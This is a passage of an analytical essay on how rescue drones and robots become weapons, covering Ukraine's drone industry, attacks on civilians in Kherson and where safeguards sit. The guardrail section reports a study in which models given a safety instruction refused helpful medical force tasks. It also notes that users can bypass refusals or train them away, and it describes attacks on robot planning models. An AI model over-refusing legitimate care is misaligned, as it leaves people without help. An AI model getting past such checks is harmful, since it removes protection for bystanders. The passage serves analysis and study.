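Suppose the drone in the valley flags a pale shape under a tree. If the team checks it and finds a rock, it has wasted ten minutes, which counts as a loss of 1. If the shape is the walker and the team flies on, she may die, which counts as a loss of 99. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. With these losses, the team should check any shape with a better than 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 percent, chance of being her. At exactly 1 percent, the two choices have the same expected loss. Out of 100 such shapes, the team would expect 99 to be rocks, so checking them all would lose 99, and flying past them all would also lose 99 because one would be the walker.

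When a false alarm could kill someone and a miss only lets a target get away, the harms are reversed and the bar becomes 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99 percent. A weapon that kept the rescue team's setting would act on all 100 of those shapes and be wrong 99 times. A detector with rescue settings is therefore unfit for any use of force. A police force that thought stopping the wrong person was half as bad as losing a suspect would have a bar in between, at 33 percent.

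Raising the threshold to 99 percent would not make the detector fit for use in decisions about force. A detector's score is often not a true probability. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold that best balanced errors for each detector on HERIDAL, they got 0.99 for one, 0.65 for another and 0.45 for the last. Users would have to check a detector's scores against results from the place and conditions where they meant to use it before treating 0.99 as 99 percent certainty. Thresholds also don't transfer reliably, since one that worked in one place overshot badly in others.

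The other reason is that the detector only estimates whether a shape is a person. That is all a search team needs to know, but the law of war lets soldiers attack only some people and requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Detecting a lost walker with high confidence is a correct result for the search team, but a weapon that treated the same detection as a target would attack a civilian.

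The mismatch also harms rescue when an army lends a scouting drone after a flood. If the drone's software reports only near-certain detections, or recognises vehicles but not people, it will miss families on rooftops. The crew would have to change the settings first or watch the video themselves.

A threshold is only a number in a settings file, so it gives little protection against deliberate misuse. Showing that the number means what the user thinks it means takes far longer than changing it.

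### Why civilian technology may not be ready for defence

The strongest published case that the roles share less than they seem to is *Software-Defined Defence*, an August white paper from fortiss, a research institute in Munich. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) conclude that "civil-proven technology is not automatically defence-ready". They think most of the engineering that armies need already exists in cars, factories and power grids, and that disaster response can use much of the same technology. They ask what engineers must add before civil technology works against an enemy.

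Testing is one of the gaps between rescue and strike systems. The fortiss tool OpenSBT searches simulated traffic for situations in which an automated driving function fails, and its developers have tried it on emergency braking with the parts maker DENSO. Those trials covered faults and rare situations, but not jamming or false signals. Sofia and colleagues point out that a safety argument based on such tests no longer holds when an adversary is present.

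Civilian engineers also usually design a machine to stop when it meets conditions they did not plan for. The Bonn drone does this when it finds no clear path. In combat, stopping can mean failing the mission or losing the machine, so an army wants it to carry on with reduced abilities. Sofia and colleagues reasonably group crisis management with defence here, because a drone that halts in smoke may be no use to a fire crew either.

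Communications have a similar gap. Engineers know how to guarantee that messages arrive on time over a working network, and how to store and forward them when the network keeps failing. The fortiss team has demonstrated store-and-forward for emergency and rescue scenarios. Nobody has worked out how to switch from the first method to the second when jamming starts, or back again when it ends.

Certification is also slow. Software may change every week, while defence rules assume that a product stays the same after approval. Sofia and colleagues want re-approval to cover only the part that changed, and they expect a demonstration of this between 2027 and 2029. They leave trials of override and abort controls with real operators until 2029 or 2030, which is late because armies already use AI-assisted weapons.

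In the paper, Fortiss offers itself as a partner for defence projects, so it gains if readers believe both that its civilian work will transfer and that the transfer needs more research. It also rated the readiness of its own tools. But the gaps it reports are specific enough to check, and they match what happened when Venkat and Anjali moved search detectors to new terrain.

The white paper is less informative about how hard it is to turn civilian technology into a weapon in practice, because its standard is a system that a German certifying authority would approve. Ukrainian units have not waited for such approval. CSIS found that for expendable drones, the savings from ready-made open-source vision software often outweigh the benefits of a custom design. If one drone fails, the crew can launch another. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million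 drones. The great majority relied on a human pilot and the flight-control layer, which needs no adaptation.

The gap between civilian and defence readiness therefore holds back armies that care about certification, but it does little to stop a user who will accept a high rate of failure, including failures that kill bystanders.

### Whether general robot models make switching easier

A user can give a large pre-trained robot model a new job with an instruction or a few examples instead of writing new software. If Righetti and Boulanin are right that such general models will make misuse easier, some layers that now need adaptation will soon move between roles without changes.

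In a small test, Venkat and Anjali compared YOLO11n trained only on everyday photographs with the same detector retrained on about a thousand mountain pictures. From 117 metres, the general version had the walker among its top predictions in at most 16 percent of frames, against up to 92 percent for the retrained one. At nine metres the general version did better, with 88 percent against 69 percent at best. General training let the detector learn the new job from relatively few pictures, but it still needed examples from that job, and retraining made it worse at close range.

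The size of general models limits where they can run. OpenVLA, an openly released model from 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot-arm movements, has seven billion parameters, compared with 2.6 million for YOLO11n. Developers have since made smaller general models, but a cheap one-way drone still carries a cheap chip, which is one reason Ukrainian companies prefer small models they can update quickly. General models fit more easily on a computer on the ground, or on a walking robot such as those in the Carnegie Mellon team, which used computers with 64 gigabytes of memory.

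Where a general model fits, users no longer need to collect and label pictures for one purpose, the work that most clearly separates the roles today. A rescue service that answers to the public must still measure how often the robot is wrong in its new job and decide what error rate is acceptable before relying on it. An armed group can skip those steps, so general models may save the group more effort than they save rescuers.

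## How commercial drones became weapons in Ukraine

Turning commercial drones into weapons in Ukraine has taken volunteers, workshops, contracts and a great deal of money, whereas general robot models may one day let an armed group change a machine's role with a written instruction. People in Ukraine started with camera drones from shops. Four and a half years later, Ukrainian factories build millions of strike drones, often with civilian parts, and the army is only now preparing to replace the shop-bought model it relied on at the start.

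### From camera drones to workshops

Private companies in Ukraine began making high-altitude reconnaissance drones after Russia invaded the Donbas in 2014, CSIS reports. Ukrainians have also used Chinese drones or designs since that year, according to *Ukraine Copies Chinese Drone Design* (2026), an article on the military news site StrategyPage. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, volunteers supplied camera drones from ordinary shops, some of them in Finland. Some companies also donated equipment, including Quantum Systems, which sent a few of its Vector reconnaissance drones that March. CSIS later counted more than 500 Vectors in Ukraine.

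Soldiers can scout the enemy with an unaltered camera drone, so the maker's only real chance to prevent this is to refuse the sale. But a volunteer buying two drones for them in Helsinki looks like any other customer.

Drone footage was more of a problem than the drones themselves because someone had to watch it. The volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 with video from fixed cameras beside main roads used by Russian columns. Those cameras became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the fighting settled along a front. The team moved to drone footage, which was far more plentiful and showed vehicles at many angles and sizes. The team also wrote common labelling rules so that volunteers and private companies could add to one collection of images, which companies now use to train military detectors.

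Soldiers also began to arm commercial drones they already had, so they needed no new supplier. Meanwhile, Ukrainians were learning to make their own drones. StrategyPage reports that in 2023 they were building them from foreign parts, often at home or in scattered workshops. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones.

Arming a Mavic repurposes a finished product, and its maker can object, as DJI did in 2022. A workshop that assembles an FPV drone for the front is making a weapon from the start and repurposes only the parts and software. A company that sells motors has much less basis for objecting than DJI had, since the same motor could go into a racing drone. The makers' case for enforcing the role boundary is therefore strongest for the first months of the war and weakens as workshops supply more of the drones.

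The same FPV airframe can serve as a weapon, a scout or a radio relay, so a workshop could mass-produce one model and let the unit that received it choose the role. This suited an army whose needs changed every few weeks, but it also means that Ukraine's production figures, which count airframes, are only a rough guide to the number of weapons.

### Factories, contracts and an online store

OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, counted 41 new companies entering the industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. The state had to approve what they made. CSIS reports that the military accepted 140 Ukrainian drone systems in the first nine months of 2024, out of a little over 200 since the invasion began.

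Output grew even faster. Ukrainian companies made about two million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPV drones, according to figures CSIS took partly from the defence minister. StrategyPage puts the 2025 total at about four million. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making ten million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He said people had doubted his first promise of one million.

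The ten million figure is uncertain. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site summarising a *New York Times* report, wrote in March 2026 that Ukraine was deploying 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year. Both numbers may be right, because crews reuse some drones and others sit in stores or break before anyone flies them. The president may instead have been describing what the factories could make with enough orders.

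On 11 October 2026 the defence ministry announced that its procurement agency's drone orders so far that year were 5.5 times those of the same months of 2025, and its deliveries almost 3.7 times. Powers (2026) reported this for the Kyiv Independent in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the headline contains two errors. The ministry's figures are for orders and deliveries, which can rise without a matching rise in production, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270 percent.

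The ministry gave part of the credit to foreign partners. The European Union had paid Ukraine 1.2 billion euros for drones and missiles four days earlier, and 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to Kyiv by the end of 2026 was still unspent. Few armed groups or governments could find customers and lenders on that scale.

In 2022 volunteers bought drones for the army from electronics shops. Since mid-2025 front-line units have been able to order from DOT-Chain Defence, a state-run online store that sells only goods for military use. More than 500 combat units use it to order drones, munitions, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment, and one in five drones that the procurement agency buys now comes through the store (Mukhina, 2026, *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*).

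### Guidance modules for drones already in service

Ukrainian companies have also changed what existing drones can do by selling the software separately. CSIS describes modules that consist of a chip loaded with software, sometimes with a camera, and are usually smaller than a bar of soap. One module may recognise targets, and another may steer the last part of the flight when jamming has cut off the pilot. Manufacturers put them in small FPV drones, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles.

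This splits the work between companies. Airframe makers don't need staff who understand computer vision, and software firms don't need factories. The defence ministry has encouraged the split by classing modules as separate products, with their own approval and purchasing process. It also lets vetted companies train their models on selected parts of the Avengers collection, inside a protected system, so small firms can use data they could never have gathered themselves.

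According to CSIS, guidance of this kind raises the share of attacks that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These drone counts are consistent with the success rates, since a unit would expect to use about eight drones per hit at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. But CSIS drew on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, who all have reasons to favor the modules, and it does not report the number of flights.

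Training also became much shorter. Soldiers can learn to operate drones with these functions in half an hour to a day, while manual flying takes many hours of practice. Shorter training makes repurposing easier in general, because a shortage of skilled pilots had been one obstacle.

The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about half a percent of that year's output. An order for 33,000 Auterion kits followed in 2025. In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, tested seven drones that can finish an approach to a moving ground target by themselves, and recommended six for purchase. InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though the ministry did not give the January figure. The ministry called the trial the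 first large test of the technology under one scenario with set criteria.

The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the weapon. With this kind of drone, the person decides before the last part of the flight, and software then steers. This gives the person less control than steering the whole way. An army can add the software to a drone it already owns with a module the size of a bar of soap.

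### Chinese parts and the Mavics still in use

CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies made 96.2 percent of the drones Ukraine's armed forces used in 2024. A drone counts as Ukrainian if a Ukrainian company assembles it, even if the parts are imported. At the beginning of 2024, nearly 90 percent of the drone parts Ukraine imported came directly from China, according to customs data in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

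The dependence was still strong a year and a half later. In October 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, published a survey of manufacturers. *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine's Surging Drone Industry* (2025), a brief from the American think tank FDD, reports that the survey found an overwhelming reliance on Chinese parts. The institute also asked what would happen when grey markets dried up and volunteer networks could no longer fill the gaps, which suggests that volunteers were still bringing in supplies more than three years into the war.

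In the first eight months of 2026, 28 percent of imported parts came directly from China. The Associated Press warns against reading too much into the drop, because many parts that customs records list as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories. Chinese export controls had pushed Ukrainian buyers towards middlemen in other countries. Still, some of the change is real. Vyriy, which makes attack drones, bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years earlier, and its founder says that 70 to 80 percent are now Ukrainian.

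Cost keeps Ukraine from giving up Chinese drone parts. DroneXL reports that a Chinese motor costs around $70 and a Ukrainian one about $150. For a quadcopter's four motors, the difference is about $320, or nearly $3 million a day if all 9,000 drones that Ukraine deploys daily were new quadcopters. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told the Associated Press that using only Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. Ukraine has shown that it can build a drone without Chinese components, but for now that ability is a backup in case the supply is cut off.

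Thermal cameras are the hardest part to replace. Ukrainian companies design the cameras but import the sensors and lenses. Chinese lenses are far cheaper than European ones because China has plenty of germanium, a key raw material. Search teams need the same kind of camera to find people at night, so tighter Chinese export limits meant to hinder weapons could also make rescue drones more expensive. China's foreign ministry and DJI both say they oppose military use of civilian drones.

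Finished commercial drones are now a small part of what the state buys. By June 2026 the defence ministry was reporting that 95 percent of the drones its procurement agency bought were Ukrainian-made, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *95% дронів, які закуповуються для Сил оборони, вироблені в Україні*. The other 5 percent is the closest available figure for drones that arrive ready-made from abroad, but it is a poor one. It may include foreign military models, and it leaves out drones that volunteers and units buy themselves, which is how the Mavics first arrived.

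The Mavic is proving harder to replace than its share of purchases would suggest. On 12 November 2026 the defence ministry announced that it and Brave1 had tested Mavic-type scouting drones from nine Ukrainian manufacturers for jamming resistance, video links and flight time. Those that did well are now moving to contracts, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони на заміну Mavic пройшли тестування* (2026). Ukraine thus took over production of strike drones first and is only now beginning to take over production of scouting drones. DJI had already spent years developing a camera drone that almost anyone can fly, and soldiers could benefit from that work by buying one.

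The Mavic is still a rescue drone too, and soldiers' use of it has not made it any less useful for finding lost walkers.

### The June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four airfields deep inside Russia with small FPV drones. Trucks had carried the drones into the country inside wooden cabins. The operation, called Spider's Web, used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and covered three time zones, according to Scroll.media's *Spider's Web*. One airfield was in the Irkutsk region, almost 2,500 miles from Ukraine. Zelensky said that planning took a year and a half, that the office running the operation in Russia was opposite a Russian intelligence headquarters, and that the people who helped had left the country before the attack.

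Estimates of the damage differ widely. The SBU counted 41 aircraft hit, worth more than $7 billion, including 34 percent of the strategic cruise missile carriers at Russia's main airfields. Some reports describe all 41 as destroyed, but Rudra writes in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* that the number includes damaged aircraft. Hamill (2025) reports in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* that the United States estimated about 20 aircraft hit and 10 destroyed. By that estimate, Ukraine hit roughly one aircraft for every six drones, which is still a high return because a bomber costs far more than an FPV drone.

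The news site 404 Media reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, and Rudra says videos of the attack show this. The autopilot kept the drones stable and let operators set their routes, as it does for a survey or a search. People steered with help from AI software, and if a drone lost its connection, it could in some cases continue along its planned route. Search drones also need a plan for a lost signal, since ridges, like jammers, can block radio signals.

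ArduPilot had already been used militarily. That February, Russian forces had found traces of the software in a captured heavy drone. But the attack on the bombers drew far more attention and renewed interest in the project's three founders, Chris Anderson, Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short. Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, had built an early autopilot from a Lego robotics kit in 2007 and set up a website for hobbyists. Two years later, Muñoz won a competition for autonomous vehicles with a helicopter that ran ArduPilot. The project's stated purposes include search and rescue, mapping and farming.

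Anderson posted that 18 years after the three created ArduPilot, "here it is destroying large parts of the Russian air force. Crazy". Short wrote that ArduPilot drones had "just took out half the Russian strategic bomber fleet", which is more than even Ukraine claimed, and added, "I just wanted to make flying robots". Both men sound astonished, and neither condemns the attack in his post. The current developers' code of conduct bars them from helping with weapons, but it could not prevent the attack.

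Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, thinks this is right. She told Hamill that open-source licences don't restrict who uses software or why, and that such decisions are for lawmakers. She said Russia could use ArduPilot just as easily, and compared restricting the code because of the attack to banning knives after a stabbing.

The comparison with a knife leaves out that anyone can copy a good autopilot a million times for free, and each copy flies as well as the first. That makes the software more useful to an army than a knife, but it also increases the benefits to everyone else. Brock's argument that rules should deal with uses is stronger, though such a rule would have changed little here. Bombers at an air base are a military target that a country under attack may strike, so a law against unlawful attacks would not have prohibited the operation.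 This answer will not satisfy people who want to keep rescue software out of weapons altogether.

### Shop-bought drones against civilians in Kherson

Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling through the southern city of Kherson on 28 September 2024 when a drone took off from the roof of a house. It followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. For *Hunted From Above* (2025), Human Rights Watch verified two videos that the drone recorded and Russian military-affiliated channels posted on Telegram. One shows her swerving as the drone chases her.

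Kherson lies on the Dnipro river, and Russian forces hold the opposite bank. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, covers attacks in Kherson from July 2024. The Commission, three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 videos and geolocated 124 of them. It found that Russian soldiers had mostly used widely sold civilian drones, which they modified to drop explosives and could fly again. Less often, they used drones that explode on impact.

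Ukraine's prosecutor general counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The governor reported about 3,300 drone attacks in one month in the summer of 2024. Operators chased people who were walking, waiting for buses or driving to work. Many of the victims were older people who couldn't move quickly enough to escape.

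The Commission based its conclusion that the attacks were deliberate largely on video from the drones' cameras. Most attacks took place in daylight, and hundreds of videos show that the operator could see a civilian and attacked anyway. Telegram channels linked to the military units published the footage almost daily, along with a map of a "red zone" in which they said any vehicle was a target. Better video, which helps rescue teams avoid mistakes, gave these operators a clear view of the people they meant to kill.

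The Commission found that the individual attacks were war crimes, and that together they amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, committed under an organisational policy. In October 2025 it extended these findings in the United Nations' *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). By then it had documented the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions, and had identified the units and commanders responsible. In May it had said only that the attacks might also be a crime against humanity of forcible transfer, but in October it concluded that they were, because they drove thousands of people from their homes.

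Russia has accused Ukraine of similar attacks on civilians in Russian-occupied areas. The Commission could not corroborate the allegations in May 2025. It could not finish its investigation by October because Russia did not grant it access or respond to its questions, and because the Commission feared for witnesses' safety.

Drone operators also targeted ambulances and fire engines, and some people died because help didn't reach them in time. In November 2024, an explosive from a drone badly wounded a 45-year-old man riding a moped, and a drone dropped two more on the ambulance while its crew was treating him, according to *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces' drone attacks against civilians* (2025), the Commission's press release as carried by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. Residents learned to run when they heard a small drone, so a rescue team that sent up its own quadcopter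 to look for the wounded would probably frighten the people it was trying to find.

Human Rights Watch identified drones from three makers in the attacks: the Chinese companies DJI and Autel, and Sudoplatov, a Russian group that describes itself as a volunteer organisation. DJI and Autel replied that combat use goes against their policies and described steps they take to prevent it. Sudoplatov did not reply. Human Rights Watch asks drone companies to set up a way for the public to report such attacks, pass the reports on to retailers, and require retailers to restrict sales to customers involved. It also asks them to help investigators read flight logs. These are modest requests, and the last may be the most useful, because flight logs may help convict an attacker even when the manufacturer couldn't prevent the attack.

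Kherson is a hard case for people who would leave the boundary to the user's chain of command, because they assume that officers will restrain soldiers. According to the Commission, these units worked under a centralised command, and in May 2025 the Commission had no information that Russian authorities had taken any steps to stop the crimes. A chain of command can carry out a criminal policy as efficiently as a lawful one, and then only an outside court or an opposing army can enforce the limit.

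### What other groups could repeat

Hamill opened his article on the bomber attack by warning that it is now frighteningly easy for independent actors to make weapons that only states once had. Spider's Web is an odd example of this because a state security service carried it out. The service planned the attack for 18 months, smuggled 117 drones across a border, found an operator for each and got its helpers out of the country. A lone attacker could download the same autopilot in a few minutes but would not have the service's other resources.

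The early steps in turning commercial drones into weapons are easy to copy elsewhere. Anyone can scout with a shop-bought drone, and Islamic State was using commercial drones years before the invasion of Ukraine. RUSI (2025), a British defence research institute, credits widespread access to Chinese commercial drones and parts with transforming the war, and people in most countries can buy the same products. The attacks in Kherson needed no AI guidance or factory. A small non-state group could copy a single attack, which is reason enough to worry, although the Commission took the long campaign as evidence of planning and resources.

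Ukraine's production of millions of drones was supported by a government that bought nearly everything its companies could make, allies who helped to pay, and soldiers who reported failures. Artur Savchii, an analyst at the Serpens Center in Kyiv, told the Associated Press that manufacturers can redesign Ukrainian-made drones in days to meet frontline needs, while changes can take months to pass through foreign supply chains. A country at peace might make slower progress with the same money because it would not be testing its drones against an enemy every day.

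Ukraine also had many skilled people who were willing to change jobs. Before the war, the Ukrainian start-up Respeecher made artificial voices for Hollywood productions. According to CSIS, it adapted its expertise to Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. A government could hardly have planned for a voice-cloning company to help with air defence. Such adaptation requires a large technical community whose members believe in the cause, and the invasion gave Ukrainians that belief.

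Some of these conditions are becoming less important. Modules that guide a drone through its last few seconds of flight reduce the need for skilled pilots, and AI coding assistants reduce the need for experienced programmers. Ukraine's partners can also skip most of the process and buy the result. The EU and Ukraine started a joint drone alliance in September 2026, and Britain has signed an agreement to develop swarms of AI drones using Ukrainian battlefield data, Powers reports. This equipment is military from the outset, so governments can control it under ordinary arms export laws, which never applied to most of the camera drones that volunteers carried across the border in 2022.

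## Which safeguards survive modification

Volunteers carried camera drones into Ukraine in 2022, and the safeguards the makers had installed did not keep the drones out of the fighting. A maker or a government can put a limit in the machine itself, in the AI model that runs it, in the terms of sale, on a network the machine depends on, or with outside parties who check the machine's identity. Where the limit is placed largely determines who controls it once the robot has a new owner, and whether that owner can remove it by altering the robot. Even a limit that survives modification is a poor role boundary if it stops a rescue flight as readily as an attack.

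### In the machine: DJI's geofencing

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules and no regulator had asked for it. The drone used satellite positioning to detect when it was near a restricted area such as an airport, a prison or a government building. In the most sensitive areas, pilots could not fly until DJI sent them an unlocking licence.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator (DJI, 2025). Pilots who approach such a zone now get an alert in the flight app and decide whether to continue. They still need the FAA's permission, but the drone no longer blocks flights that lack it. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

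Some critics thought the American change was politically motivated. DJI replied that the system had always been an "educational - not an enforcement - tool". That description fits the system's original purpose, which was to keep pilots from straying into restricted airspace by accident, but not how the old zones worked. A pilot who had instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request by hand. Grounding DJI drones across Ukraine with the same system, as the company offered to do in 2022, would also have been enforcement.

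DJI made the change partly because the wait had delayed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. A geofence responds to a drone's location, so it blocked a rescue team looking for a confused patient beside a runway just as it blocked a prankster.

In practice, the owner controls a drone's geofence after the sale. The fence is software in the drone and its app, and it disappears if someone rebuilds the drone around a different flight controller. FPV drones that workshops assemble on Betaflight never have DJI's fence. When DJI changes its maps, operators have to connect the app to the internet and accept the new ones, and an owner planning an attack would have no reason to accept a stricter map. Geofencing therefore works best on careless pilots, the people DJI designed it for.

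### In the AI model

A geofence responds only to a robot's position, but an AI model that controls a robot can respond to what someone asks it to do. In principle, the model could therefore refuse a request to hurt a person but carry out a request to treat one. Checks of this kind, inside or around a model, are called guardrails.

In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested how well a simple guardrail separates helpful uses of force from harmful ones. They showed a scene to vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, and asked each model to plan how hard a robot arm should push or twist, in which direction and for how long. Three of the tasks would help the person in the picture: setting a dislocated wrist, making the first cut of a stomach operation and massaging a neck. The other three would injure the same parts of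 the body. The researchers sent 1,800 requests and counted a reply as helpful or harmful, depending on the task, if the planned force exceeded a fixed level.

Half of the requests included an extra safety instruction. It quoted the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It also instructed the model to stop and plan no force if its answer might break that law.

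In a second experiment, the team asked the models how firmly a robot hand should grip a wrist or a neck. Some of the tasks needed little force, such as checking a swollen wrist for a fracture. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model produced a plan, first without the safety instruction and then with it.

| Model | Harmful pushes and twists | Helpful pushes and twists | Helpful grips |
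|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84 → 27 | 75 → 72 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55 → 32 | 44 → 25 | 99 → 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 → 0 | 31 → 18 | 73 → 0 |
| Average | 53 → 19 | 50 → 38 | 91 → 45 |

Harmful grips fell from 67 percent of requests to under 2 percent. The instruction reduced harm more than help in both experiments, so the models were making some distinction between the roles, but the loss of help was still large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped planning any grip, including the gentle ones a medic would use to look for a broken bone. Plans for the surgical cut fell from 49 percent to 30 percent, while plans for the neck massage stayed at 33 percent.

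Asimov's law counts inaction as harm, yet the models were instructed to do nothing when in doubt. When a person is bleeding heavily, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, even though a tight bandage on a wounded leg hurts. Rescue work includes many tasks in which a robot would have to use force on someone's body for that person's good, and a guardrail that treats force as a warning sign will fail most often in these tasks.

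No robot moved in the experiment, and nobody checked whether a "helpful" plan would have set the wrist. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may judge such requests better. Xie and colleagues chose a simple instruction and call their case studies limited. They expect the tension between capability and harm to outlast current methods, but they reject the conclusion that robots should learn without safeguards.

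Users can bypass a model's refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public and alterable, can train the refusals away. The supplier's control after the sale therefore depends on where the model runs. The supplier can correct the model's behaviour or close an account if the model runs on its servers, but the owner keeps a model that runs on the robot permanently. An instruction like the one in the Colorado experiment is a weaker safeguard still, because it is a paragraph of text that whoever writes the robot's software can leave out.

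Engineers can also put the check between the model and the motors. The Bonn search drone has a simple version: its obstacle software bends or stops a commanded path whatever the operator wants. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built a more general one, RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. People write safety rules in advance, and a trusted language model, separate from the one that plans the robot's work, interprets them for the robot's surroundings. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits would become a ban on parking in one particular doorway. The system expresses the result as logical constraints, and another program changes the robot's plan as little as it can to satisfy them. When the team attacked the planning model to make it misbehave, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent,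 without harming performance on safe plans.

A separate guardrail survives retraining of the planning model because it doesn't depend on that model behaving well. But an owner who controls the robot's computer can delete the guardrail, just as any ROS user can swap one program for another. The guardrail also enforces whatever rules it is given, and an army could write rules that protect only its own soldiers. Xie and colleagues report that earlier researchers who gave robots written rules did not test them on kind acts that need force. Nobody yet knows how many rescues such a guardrail would block.

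### In the contract or the sale

Unlike geofences, contracts and export rules can explicitly forbid a particular use. Boston Dynamics, for example, can end the licence of a customer who arms a Spot robot. A contract still applies after the owner modifies the robot, but it binds only the buyer who signed it, and the company must learn of a breach before it can act. Releasing code only to approved users has the same weakness once one of them passes on a copy.

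Governments can restrict exports instead. Since September 2023, China's commerce ministry has required exporters to get licences for certain drones and drone parts, including some engines, lasers and radio equipment. A year later it lifted a temporary control on some consumer drones and added certain infrared imaging equipment to the licensing list. It also forbids companies to export any civilian drone, whether or not it needs a licence, if they know that the buyer wants it for military purposes. On paper, this last rule is the kind of role boundary that the 2022 open letter asked lawmakers to set.

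Export controls have a poor record with finished drones, as the Chinese models used in the Kherson attacks showed. The controls depend on what the exporter knows, and the exporter may not know whether a wholesaler in Poland is buying for mountain rescuers or for a brigade near Kharkiv. Once the drones have crossed the border, the ministry has no control over them.

The controls have had more effect on parts, pushing Ukrainian buyers to middlemen and giving some manufacturers a reason to buy domestically. An export rule can make weapons more expensive and slower to build for a while, but it also gives the affected country a reason to stop relying on the exporter. The infrared restrictions also don't distinguish between roles, and search teams need the same cameras.

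Satellite terminals have also got past sales limits. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has never been officially sold in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that had come through third countries, with accounts in the names of front men. SpaceX could still cut off these terminals, because they don't work without its satellites.

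### In the network: Starlink in February 2026

A service-side control is a limit that a supplier keeps on its own network or accounts rather than inside the machine. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had a strong reason to use one, because Russian units had fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones. The satellite link was hard to jam and let a pilot steer from far away. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the Molniya, a cheap drone partly made of plywood and foam, usually reached about 30 kilometres. With Starlink, Russian crews used it in January 2026 in a campaign against traffic on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

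Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, showed SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, evidence that Starlink was guiding such drones past Ukrainian jamming. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia builds Rassvet satellite network to replace lost Starlink access* that Musk agreed to help on their first call. Ukraine's public justification was an attack on a passenger train on 27 January that killed at least five people. The institute's analysts cite a Ukrainian specialist who thought the drones in that attack had probably passed signals among themselves and only possibly used Starlink.

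SpaceX and Ukraine applied two limits to Starlink terminals. By 31 January, terminals that moved too fast were losing their connection. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) puts the threshold at 90 kilometres an hour, and The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* puts it at roughly 75 to 90, just under the cruising speed of the strike drones. On 2 February Fedorov announced the second limit, a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the Delta battlefield system, and civilians used public service centres or a state website. SpaceX disconnected the rest, and by 5 February the first approved terminals were working.

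#### How large the effect was

Russian front-line units reported losing up to 90 percent of their internet connectivity, according to Aris. Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation that used to publicise exactly where it had struck, stopped giving locations after 4 February. Ukrainian soldiers told The Insider that the Molniya drones that had been attacking their supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

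The effect on ground fighting is less certain. Ukraine's general staff recorded 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day in the following week. The Insider reports a daily average of about 180 Russian attacks across January and February, so the drop was a return to near-normal levels after an exceptionally violent day.

A calculation from the Institute for the Study of War's data put the ground that Ukraine retook at more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, while a more cautious estimate put it at 49. The institute considered the counterattacks local and tactical, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*. It also attributed the Russians' trouble partly to disruptions to the messaging service Telegram. Ukraine had also moved large units into the area.

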